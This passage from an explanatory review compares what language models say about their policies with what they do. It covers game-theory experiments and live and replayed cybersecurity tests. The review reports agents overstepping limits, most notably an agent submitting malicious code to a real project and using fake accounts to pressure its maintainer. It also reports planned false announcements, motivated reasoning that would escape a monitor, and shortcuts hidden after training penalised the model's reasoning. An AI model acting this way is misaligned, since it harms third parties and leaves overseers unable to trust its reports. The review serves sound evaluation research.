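| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 90% | 40% | 73% |
| Mistral Small | 40% | 94% | 76% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 46% | 56% | 66% | 90% |

Some of the mistakes were arithmetic. A model might assume that 500 + 100 is more than 400 + 300. A program that adds up each option and takes the largest total can't make that error. So the programs may better reflect what the models were trying to do, but they would poorly predict what the same models do when they choose for themselves.

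Programs weren't always better. When Qwen3 was told to be altruistic, its programs never picked the altruistic option, whereas the model itself picked it 80% of the time. Mixtral and the full DeepSeek-R1 produced no valid code for this task, and most of the models produced none for the prisoner's dilemma. In rock-paper-scissors, the programs by GPT-4.5 and Mistral Small predicted that the opponent would play its most frequent move so far. That works against an opponent that always plays the same move, but it fails against one that alternates between rock and paper.

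A mismatch between the program and the model's own choices doesn't matter if a company is going to deploy the program, because then the program's behaviour is what needs testing. But if the model will choose each move itself, the program is only a prediction of those choices, and the limited evidence suggests that it can be wrong even about a single offer.

### Strategies that stay in words

A model can also write its strategy in words rather than code and then play the game itself. In *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, Sreedhar and Chilton had GPT-4 do this in a five-round ultimatum game over $1. They described each player as greedy or fair and ran ten simulations of each of the four pairings. In one version, GPT-4 wrote both players' strategies and played out the game in a single call. In the other, each player was a separate agent.

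With a single call, 20 of the 40 simulations were inconsistent with how people play, and all 20 had a flawed strategy. Many of the proposers' strategies were incomplete. One greedy proposer planned to start at ten cents and add five after each rejection, with no instructions for what to do if the responder accepted. The responders' strategies were usually complete but often out of character. For example, one supposedly greedy responder would accept 40 cents. With separate agents, only five of the 40 simulations had problems.

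Players rarely departed from their strategies. Sreedhar and Chilton write that a player failed to follow its strategy in only one of the 40 single-call simulations, although their table lists five gameplay errors. They also checked moves against how people behave, so the other four may be moves that fitted the strategy but were unlikely for a person. The separate agents made no gameplay errors. These results are encouraging, but the conditions made the strategies very easy to follow. In the single-call version, the strategy was in the same reply as the moves, the prompt told the model to follow it, and the game lasted only five rounds. An incomplete strategy is also hard to violate, because it allows any move in the cases it omits.

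*Simulating Human Strategic Behavior*, an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4 wrote incomplete proposer strategies even when explicitly told to consider both acceptance and rejection. Newer models are probably more thorough, but incomplete strategies are a problem for programs too. If the greedy proposer's plan were turned into code, the code would have to do something after an acceptance, even if it just crashed, so the model would be making up that part of the policy during the translation.

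### Policies that other players can read

In the cases so far, the other players have not seen the policy. If they can read it, the best policy may be completely different, for the same reason that a threat works only if the other side knows about it.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studied this with strategies written in ordinary language. A dictator either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes everything, and can base this choice on the text of the recipient's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and judged what the dictator's strategy required. Each of nine strategies faced all nine, including itself, in both roles.

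A player valued an amount v at ln(1 + v), so extra units mattered less to someone who already had many. Sharing therefore lowered the dictator's value by ln 61 − ln 31, or 0.68, and raised the recipient's by ln 31, or 3.43. Receiving one share made up for giving about five. The table shows the two highest-scoring strategies and the two that ignore the other player's text.

| Strategy | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
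| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share with those who would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Share with cooperators, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

If nobody could read the documents, the number of shares a strategy received would not depend on its contents. Always taking would then earn the most, since each share given lowers the giver's payoff by 0.68. In the open game, always taking came last because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. An evaluator who asks for a policy therefore has to specify who will see it, or the model must guess which of the two games it is playing.

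The outcome of a readable policy also depends on how its reader interprets it. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78, but a cooperative strategy that a dictator mistakes for an exploitative one loses 3.43, five times the loss from sharing once too often. Some policies have more than one correct reading. When two copies of "share with those who would share with me" meet, both sharing and taking are consistent with the text, and the judge chose sharing. A program that tried to decide by running its opponent would never finish, because each copy would keep running the other.

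The nine strategies were documents that Glass entered in the tournament, so they don't show what a model would write for itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs that could read each other's code. The agents rewrote their programs nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some were told to deceive when it would help, including through the appearance of their code. Only the agents told to deceive wrote programs that used feints, and they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

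This makes reading a program a risky way to judge it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Newer models would presumably do better, but running the program shows in a fraction of a second whether it cooperates, and a misleading comment can't affect the result. The evaluator has to run a program many times if it makes random choices.

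A model that expects someone to inspect its program may write a more presentable policy than the one it would follow when choosing its own moves. Evaluators can't tell from running the code whether the model wrote it with them in mind. No one seems to have compared the programs a model writes when it expects a reader with those it writes when it doesn't.

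## Gaps between what language models state and what they choose

Researchers who compare a language model's words with its choices usually ask it for a principle, an announced move or a probability rather than a full program, and then check whether its choices fit. This takes little effort, and researchers have done it with dozens of models. But a principle or a single announced move covers only part of a policy and often leaves several choices open, so it can be hard to tell whether the model departed from it.

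### General principles and concrete cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models. They wrote 23 general questions and paired each with several concrete cases. One general question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a matching case, the model had to say whether a self-driving car should hit five pedestrians or swerve and hit someone else.

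For each general question, the researchers asked ten paraphrases and recorded the share p of answers that favoured a given principle. They then recorded the share q of choices in the concrete cases that fit the same principle, and measured the gap as

D = |q − p|

They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their table of results covers only GPT and Gemini.

| Type of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
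| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Risk | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.321 | 0.632 |
| All questions | 0.371 | 0.355 |

Some of the measured gap is noise, because an absolute difference can't be negative, so random variation raises the average instead of cancelling out. A model that gives each of two answers half the time in both settings has no real gap, but with ten responses per setting, its measured gap would average about 0.18. The researchers also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. At least one of those figures must be wrong, because it is zero for a risk question where Gemini's two probabilities differed by 0.312, and the divergence is zero only when the probabilities are equal.

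A bigger problem is that a general question and its concrete cases are often about different things. Someone who thinks it acceptable, but not required, to sacrifice one person for five could still leave the car on its course. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching case, the model played a man choosing between two women. It could believe that most people care more about looks and still choose the richer woman. After a question about whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, the model had to refer to a nurse as "she" or "he". Neither answer is neutral, so a single answer doesn't show whether the model stereotypes. Always choosing "she" for a nurse and "he" for an engineer would be better evidence.

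Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the measured gap depends on which answers the model may give. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, two at a time, and ranked the values by how often each won. They built a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas that set values against each other. Some prompts forced the model to pick a side, while others also allowed it to answer "equal preference" or "depends".

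To compare the two rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, ρ between the two resulting rankings of its values was about 0.2. When it could give neutral answers in the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, ρ rose to about 0.7. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between a value's two ranks fell from 5.8 places to 3.6. Only the abstract comparisons had changed, so the gap shrank without any change in how the model handled the dilemmas.

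Forced answers create this problem because a model with no preference between privacy and respect must still pick one. The order or wording of the question may determine the answer, which then counts as much as a strong preference. Allowing neutral answers removes such cases, but it also removes a lot of data. The models gave neutral answers in between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract comparisons. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so even for the model with the fewest neutral answers, the ranking was based on only about 62 pairs.

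When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, ρ fell to around zero or below for many models. Many answered most dilemmas with "depends" or "equal preference". Mahajan and colleagues excluded those answers, so the second ranking came from the few that remained, and the low ρ doesn't mean that the models contradicted themselves.

Forcing a choice in the dilemmas makes sense for an agent that will have to act, because "depends" is not an action, although a real agent can often ask for advice or decline. There is less reason to force an answer to the abstract question, since a model can act without having ranked privacy against respect. Because the dilemmas are hypothetical and the model's choices have no consequences, these "revealed" preferences resemble entries in a strategy-method table more than direct responses.

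### Announced and actual moves

An announced move is easier to check than a principle because it names one specific choice. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, each played once by three to five players. In one, the diner's dilemma, everyone orders a cheap or an expensive dish and the group splits the bill equally. Each model received all the players' announcements in its prompt, including its own, before choosing its actual move. There was no penalty for breaking an announcement, and the models did so in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

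However, the models had not made these announcements. The researchers assigned every possible announcement in turn, so that each model would face the same opportunities. Consider a model that completely ignores the announcement assigned to it. In three of the games there are two possible moves, so it would break half of its announcements. In the other three there are six, so it would break five-sixths. If each game has equal weight, its overall rate would be

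(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) / 6 = 66.7%

GPT-5 mini's rate was 66.7% whether there were three, four or five players. It probably ignored the assigned announcements, which is different from breaking promises it had chosen to make.

The models did respond to incentives. They broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when doing so would have benefited them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would have benefited them at the group's expense. Both figures assume that the other players keep their word. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements and rate how clearly each showed that the model recognised the break. Most models usually showed little or no sign of recognising it. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model that had never made a promise might not think to mention the break.

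When models write their own announcements, an evaluator also needs to know what they intended beforehand. A model that announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one may have planned this from the start, or it may have meant to order the cheap dish and changed its mind after hearing the others' announcements. The announcement and the order are identical in both cases. To distinguish these cases, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked each model for a private plan before it announced a move, saw everyone's announcements, and made its actual choice.

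| Private plan | Announcement | Order | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest throughout |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned departure |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Change of mind |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to depart, but kept the announcement |

The experiment used the same six games. In the main comparison, five copies of one model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick) played ten rounds together, and the researchers repeated each game 20 times. This gave 1,000 sets of plan, announcement and action for each model in each game. The table shows how often the models broke their announcements in some of the games. In the El Farol game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses heavily if nobody volunteers. In the weakest-link game, everyone's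 reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

| Game | Model | Planned departure | Change of mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 96.6% | 0.1% |
| Diner's dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| Diner's dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| El Farol | GPT-5.2 | 15.9% | 33.4% |
| El Farol | Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.0% | 9.6% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 1.3% | 27.9% |
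| Volunteer's dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.5% | 34.4% |
| Weakest link | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Across the three models and six games, about 79% of the broken announcements were planned. Shi and colleagues write in their introduction that the figure was above 96% for GPT-5.2 in El Farol, but their table gives 15.9 out of 49.3 percentage points, or 32%. Their formula also counts a broken announcement as planned whenever the announcement differed from the plan, even if the action matched neither. This can't happen in games with only two moves, but in the public-goods game a model could plan to give 0 tokens, announce 5 and give 2.

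Some apparent changes of mind may be consistent with the model's policy. In the diner's dilemma, ordering the expensive dish earns a player 3.8 more whatever the others do, so their announcements give a payoff-maximising player no reason to reconsider. In El Farol and the volunteer's dilemma, the best move depends on what the others do. In El Farol, for example, a model could privately plan to stay home unless few others say they are going, announce that it is staying home, and then go because few others said they would. The prompt asked how the model would react to the announcements, but the classification used only the single intended action, so this model would count as having changed its mind even though it followed its plan.

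On the other hand, the procedure may have made the models look more consistent with their plans than they otherwise would. The prompts for the announcement and the final action both included the model's private plan and reasoning, which is like showing people their earlier answer and asking whether they want to keep it. Running some games without this reminder would show how much it matters. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the plan is only text the model wrote when asked, so it may not reflect the process that determined the move.

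Agents that often break their announcements aren't necessarily behaving selfishly either. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points per round, close to the 3 that each agent gets when all order the cheap dish, whereas the GPT-5.2 agents averaged exactly 2.

A gap can also close without any improvement in behaviour. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma but only 6% in the second. Its payoffs show that it ordered the expensive dish almost every time in both rounds, so the drop came mainly from a change in its announcements. In the public-goods game, Claude's actions also changed. It broke all of its announcements in the first round and 8% in the last, while its average contribution rose from zero to about two of its five tokens.

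### From reasoning to action

When a model explains a choice, an evaluator can check whether the choice follows from the explanation. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, divided this check into whether the stated decision follows from the reasoning and whether the action follows from the stated decision. In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played Texas hold'em poker, with four copies of the same model at each table.

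The models nearly always carried out their stated decisions. When the prompt asked for the decision on a separate, labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.3% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Flash-Lite and none for DeepSeek. When Wang's software instead searched the reasoning for phrases like "should raise", the apparent contradiction rates were 26.4%, 22.0% and 33.3%. The software often picked out the wrong move because a model considering a hand mentions several. An evaluator could easily have mistaken these errors for a serious gap between what the models said and did. Still, the low rates are less impressive than they look because the decision and the action came one after the other in the same reply. GPT-4 similarly followed its ultimatum game strategies when it wrote and played them in a single reply.

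Haiku's reasoning also had problems. In a separate test, Wang told Haiku to write down its equity (roughly, its chance of winning the hand) and its pot odds (the cost of calling divided by the pot including the call). The prompt also gave Haiku a rule to restate and apply: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is higher by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.25. Under the rule, it should have raised with any equity above 0.30, but it decided to call, saying that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30.

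Haiku's actions matched the rule in 60.6% of 791 decisions. In 65% of the errors Wang could interpret, Haiku made reasonable estimates and stated the rule correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Another 19% came from bad estimates of equity, and the rest were close calls. In 97% of the cases where Haiku misapplied the rule, it should have raised but did something more cautious. If it had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it would have erred in both directions.

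But the rule came from the prompt, and it isn't a very good one. It leaves out future bets and what an opponent's bet suggests about their cards. A sensible player with an equity of 0.42 might well call. Haiku may therefore have repeated the rule without accepting it and played by its own judgement. That is still a gap between what it wrote and what it did, but it doesn't show that Haiku can't apply rules.

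A model may also have information that it neither reports accurately nor uses well. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple linear models, called probes, on the LLMs' internal activity to predict facts the player couldn't see, such as an opponent's card or how often the opponent chose each move. In four of five tests, these predictions, which they called the LLMs' internal beliefs, were more accurate than the answers the LLMs gave when asked directly.

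The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to resemble a belief that it faced a different kind of opponent. In repeated games with two moves, this shifted the model's choices towards those it made against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in a simplified poker game, the result was close to chance. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that internal beliefs only weakly influence actions. Alternatively, the probe may find information in a form that the model doesn't use when choosing. Altering that form would then have little effect even if the model's actions closely followed its beliefs.

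The order of the options also affected the models' choices. The models often chose the best reply to the internal belief with a probability above 0.9 when it was the first option, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was the second. Writing the belief into the prompt partly corrected this, but it didn't consistently improve the models' payoffs.

### Stated chances and actual frequencies

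A policy that involves chance is harder to check, because no single move can contradict it. A player who says "one third each" in rock-paper-scissors may play rock in any given round. The evaluator has to decide how uneven the counts over many rounds must be before they are evidence of a gap.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, asked 20 models to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. All of them correctly stated that each move should have a probability of one third. The researchers collected 100 plays from each model, in separate conversations at a temperature of 1, and measured the distance between the observed shares f and equal thirds:

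δ = ½ (|f_rock − 1/3| + |f_paper − 1/3| + |f_scissors − 1/3|)

The score is 0 for a perfectly even split and 0.667 for a player who always makes the same move. Qwen 2.5 Max scored 0.667, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.637, DeepSeek-R1 0.397, GPT-4o 0.163 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.107. A player who actually chose at random would average about 0.056 over 100 plays.

A hundred plays are plenty for catching a model that almost always plays rock, but not for catching a mild preference. Suppose a model plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. The usual test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the three moves. If 100 plays happen to split exactly 40, 30 and 30, the total is

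(6.67² + 3.33² + 3.33²) / 33.3 = 2.0

To count as significant at the 5% level, it must be above 5.99. For a fixed split, the total grows in proportion to the number of plays, so this one would just reach the threshold at 300. But the counts also vary by chance, so the evaluator can't rely on getting exactly this split. The chance of detecting the preference is:

| Plays | Chance of detecting 40/30/30 |
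| --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% |
| 300 | 58% |
| 480 | 80% |
| 630 | 90% |

GPT-4 Turbo's score could be due to chance. A split of 44, 28 and 28 gives the same distance of 0.107, and that split's total of 5.1 is below the threshold. The calculation assumes that the plays are independent, which requires running each one in a separate conversation.

Guo and colleagues tried to find out why the models played unevenly. Word frequency doesn't explain it, because "paper" is more common than "rock" in large collections of text, yet most models favoured rock. The models still played unevenly when the researchers replaced the moves' names with meaningless ten-letter strings. The order of the options affected most models' choices, although 11 of the 20 favoured rock in every order.

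GPT-4.5 tended to choose the move that beats the one listed first in the prompt. When rock came first, it played paper about 70% of the time. This looks more like a strategy for beating an opponent who picks the first option than a failure to randomise. If so, GPT-4.5 played as if its opponent would not follow the equilibrium, even though it had stated that equilibrium correctly.

An evaluator can test whether a model chooses to randomise by supplying the randomness. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) did this with a horse-racing game. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and uses each horse once. In every round, both players choose a horse at the same time, and the faster horse earns its player a point. If the speeds are equal, they split the point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each choice, the software drew one of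 the model's remaining horses at random and showed it privately to the model, which could use that horse or pick another.

Yang measured how strongly a model's choices suggested that it was following the draws. He assumed that a model trying to randomise would still choose for itself some of the time. With seven horses left, such a model picks the drawn horse with probability 0.66, while a model that ignores the draw picks it with probability 1/7, or 0.14. Each match in the first round therefore multiplies the odds that the model is following the draws by 4.6, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.4.

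Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent. Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini mostly ignored the random draws, even when the prompt told them that random play was an equilibrium. With the same hint, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the draws much more when they faced each other, but went back to choosing for themselves against the weaker models. This was sensible because random play guarantees an even result on average, while deliberate choices can do better against a predictable opponent.

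### Separating the causes

A model may choose differently from its stated policy because it cannot carry out the policy, because it understood the question differently, or because it deliberately departed from the policy. Changing one factor at a time can help an evaluator identify the cause.

Randomised policies give the clearest evidence that models can be unable to follow the policies they state. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models often worked out the correct probabilities and then failed to follow them. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one move to the other as the correct probability changed. When Foster gave newer models a random-number tool, they followed the probabilities in the prompt closely, so what they had lacked was a source of randomness. A model can apparently get some of this benefit without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the prompt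 tells the model to write a random string and derive its choice from it, which made its play in rock-paper-scissors much harder for strong programs to exploit.

A random-number tool doesn't help a model that has chosen the wrong probabilities. Foster also had models play a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of side. Raising that player's prize for one of the two matches shouldn't change how often the player chooses each option in equilibrium, because those probabilities only have to make the opponent indifferent, and the opponent's prizes haven't changed. But without the tool, all six models chose the option with the large prize at least 95% of the time when the prize was at its highest. About 96% of people did the same in an earlier experiment. Even with the tool, most of the models remained exploitable, mainly because they had chosen the wrong policy rather than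 because they failed to follow it.

It is harder to show that a model understood a question differently. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into the system prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models. This suggests that the models hadn't merely lost track of their values. One explanation is that a ranking is a very incomplete policy. Ranking privacy above creativity doesn't determine whether a trivial breach of privacy outweighs a large creative benefit, so a model can accept the ranking and still choose creativity in a particular dilemma.

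Different models may also understand announcements differently. When one Llama played the diner's dilemma with four Claudes and announced first, it averaged 0.02 points per round and the Claudes averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama took the announcements as commitments while Claude took them as cheap talk. But groups of Llamas broke 98% of their own announcements in the same game, which doesn't fit well with that explanation. Llama's disadvantage also depended on the group. One Llama did worse than the four GPT-5.2 agents it played with, but when two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas earned 2.85 points more per round.

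The best evidence that models deliberately depart from what they announce comes from their private plans in *When Agents Lie*, especially in the diner's dilemma, where GPT-5.2 wrote in almost every round that it would announce one dish and order another. But the prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise their payoff, and asked separately what they planned to do and what they planned to announce. This may have suggested that the two could differ. The result shows that GPT-5.2 will plan a false announcement under those instructions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

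## Hypothetical answers and live tests of harmful conduct

Games like the diner's dilemma are easy to run and harm nobody, whatever the model chooses. It is harder to test whether an agent would attack a stranger's software or secretly do poor work, because the situations in which it might are rare and can be dangerous to create. Asking the agent what it would do is quick and safe.

Harmful conduct can be so rare that observing it is impractical. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real third party's systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. (Anthropic later found a fourth in a set the search had missed.) At that rate, an evaluator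 would need about 141,000 more runs for a 95% chance of seeing another incident.

Live tests can also hurt people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but it no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

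A third option is to simulate the agent's whole environment. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the computers and websites that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra interacted with, so its actions could not affect real ones. However, a model tested this way may detect that the environment is simulated.

A question about harmful conduct has to name the conduct, which can make the right answer obvious, as in "Would you submit malicious code to a stranger's project?" A list of conditions reveals even more. If two items differ only in whether the project's maintainer is real or simulated, the model can tell that the evaluator cares about this difference. In an actual task, the same fact might be one detail among thousands, and the model would have to notice it and see why it matters on its own.

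### Acting and answering from the same point

In the most serious of the July runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. When permitted methods failed, it turned to a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real person, to approve it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Nobody approved the code. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

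Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. In August, UK AISI still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI describes its later investigation of this question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

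Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full analysis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the run from a saved point. When a long task is about to overfill a model's context, the software replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary at the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then edited it as though the model had earlier found evidence that it was working on the real internet and that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They made as many as 16 of these edits at a time.

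The researchers started from each edited summary and either let Mythos 5 continue its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses, or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Mythos 5 therefore had the same history whether it was acting or answering. This is about as close as anyone has come to using both methods on one agent in the same situation.

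With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, and more edits made this answer more frequent. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. An evaluator relying on its answers would have wrongly predicted that it would stop.

The researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. With this section and the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, 95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 30%). The direct ban worked much better than the 16 edits, which gave the model evidence that should have led it to the same conclusion. Bans may work less well when they interfere with the task. Some versions of the July challenge mistakenly put the network needed for the solution off limits, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with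 that mistake, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Why the answers and the attacks differed

Mythos 5 was asked to judge its situation, not to predict its next move, so this is not strictly a gap between what it said it would do and what it did. A model could truthfully say that an attack would harm a real person and, if asked, that it was going to attack anyway. But most evaluators would take the first answer as a sign that the model would not attack, which would have been a mistake here. Asking the model both questions from the same summary would show whether it can at least predict what it does.

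The answers also depended on which question the researchers asked. Of the seven models tested, six frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

One fairly innocent explanation is that asking about harm makes the model consider it when it otherwise might not. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes considered the danger and then carried on.

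Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue with its approach. For example, the model often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although people who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared.

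That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so any wrong conclusion had to be that the maintainer was simulated. A bad argument could also lead to the true conclusion, but a reader is less likely to notice it. Two other findings support the researchers' explanation better. Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence for this had not improved.

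The researchers also suggest that Mythos 5's safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They can't test this without details of the training. If true, it would be a serious problem for evaluators who rely on asking models what they would do, because training on short questions about right and wrong would improve the answers they collect more than the models' conduct in long tasks.

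### How the starting point changes the rate

The replays began when Mythos 5 already had a plan of attack in its summary, so they measured only whether a model would carry out such a plan. To measure how often a model would get that far, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which the model started with only a record of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. The table compares the two experiments.

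| Model | Replays: often attacked despite saying it would do harm | New scenarios: tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Excluded | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Yes | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Yes | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | No attacks | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 often went through with an attack that was already under way but rarely reached that stage in a new scenario. If a model reaches the point of attacking with probability b and then goes ahead with probability g, the overall rate is b × g. A model with g = 50% and b = 0.6% would attack in 0.3% of runs. The two experiments used different scenarios, so the table doesn't give b for any model, but it does show that either number alone could be misleading. XenoSpectrum describes a similar pattern in the incident analyses, where recognising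 harm early reduced attacks but attacks that had begun almost never stopped.

A hypothetical question has the same limitation. "Suppose you had written malicious code and were about to submit it" is a question about g. The answer doesn't show whether the model would never get into that position or would often get there by steps that each look harmless.

A rate of zero can also have different causes. When Opus 5 and the later Claude models did not carry out an attack, they mostly wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's 0% rate might therefore rise if the attack were easier.

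Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports yet another rate for the live runs. Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The only other affected run was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The five remaining models had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each, and a model that misbehaved in a quarter of runs would still have a 7.5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine runs.

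### Training that changes what a model writes

The AISI researchers learned a great deal from the models' written reasoning. But that reasoning is also text the models produce, and training can change it without changing their conduct to match.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

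If those percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, it mentioned 88.8% of them before the training and 63.6% after. That change alone would reduce the number of mentions by 28%, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before. The rest of the drop could mean that it took fewer shortcuts, or that it wrote less about ones it considered and rejected. Someone who counted only the mentions would have attributed a 61% improvement to the training, although an unknown part of that came from the model writing less about shortcuts.

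Google cites the accident as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The same concern applies to stated policies. If a developer trains a model to give better answers to "what would you do?", the answers will probably improve, but the developer will need another way to find out whether the model's conduct has improved too. Questions left out of training are a better check, though a model may well recognise a new question of a familiar type.

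A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such an accident. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's invalid arguments made its actions look justified.

### Work that is worse than it should be

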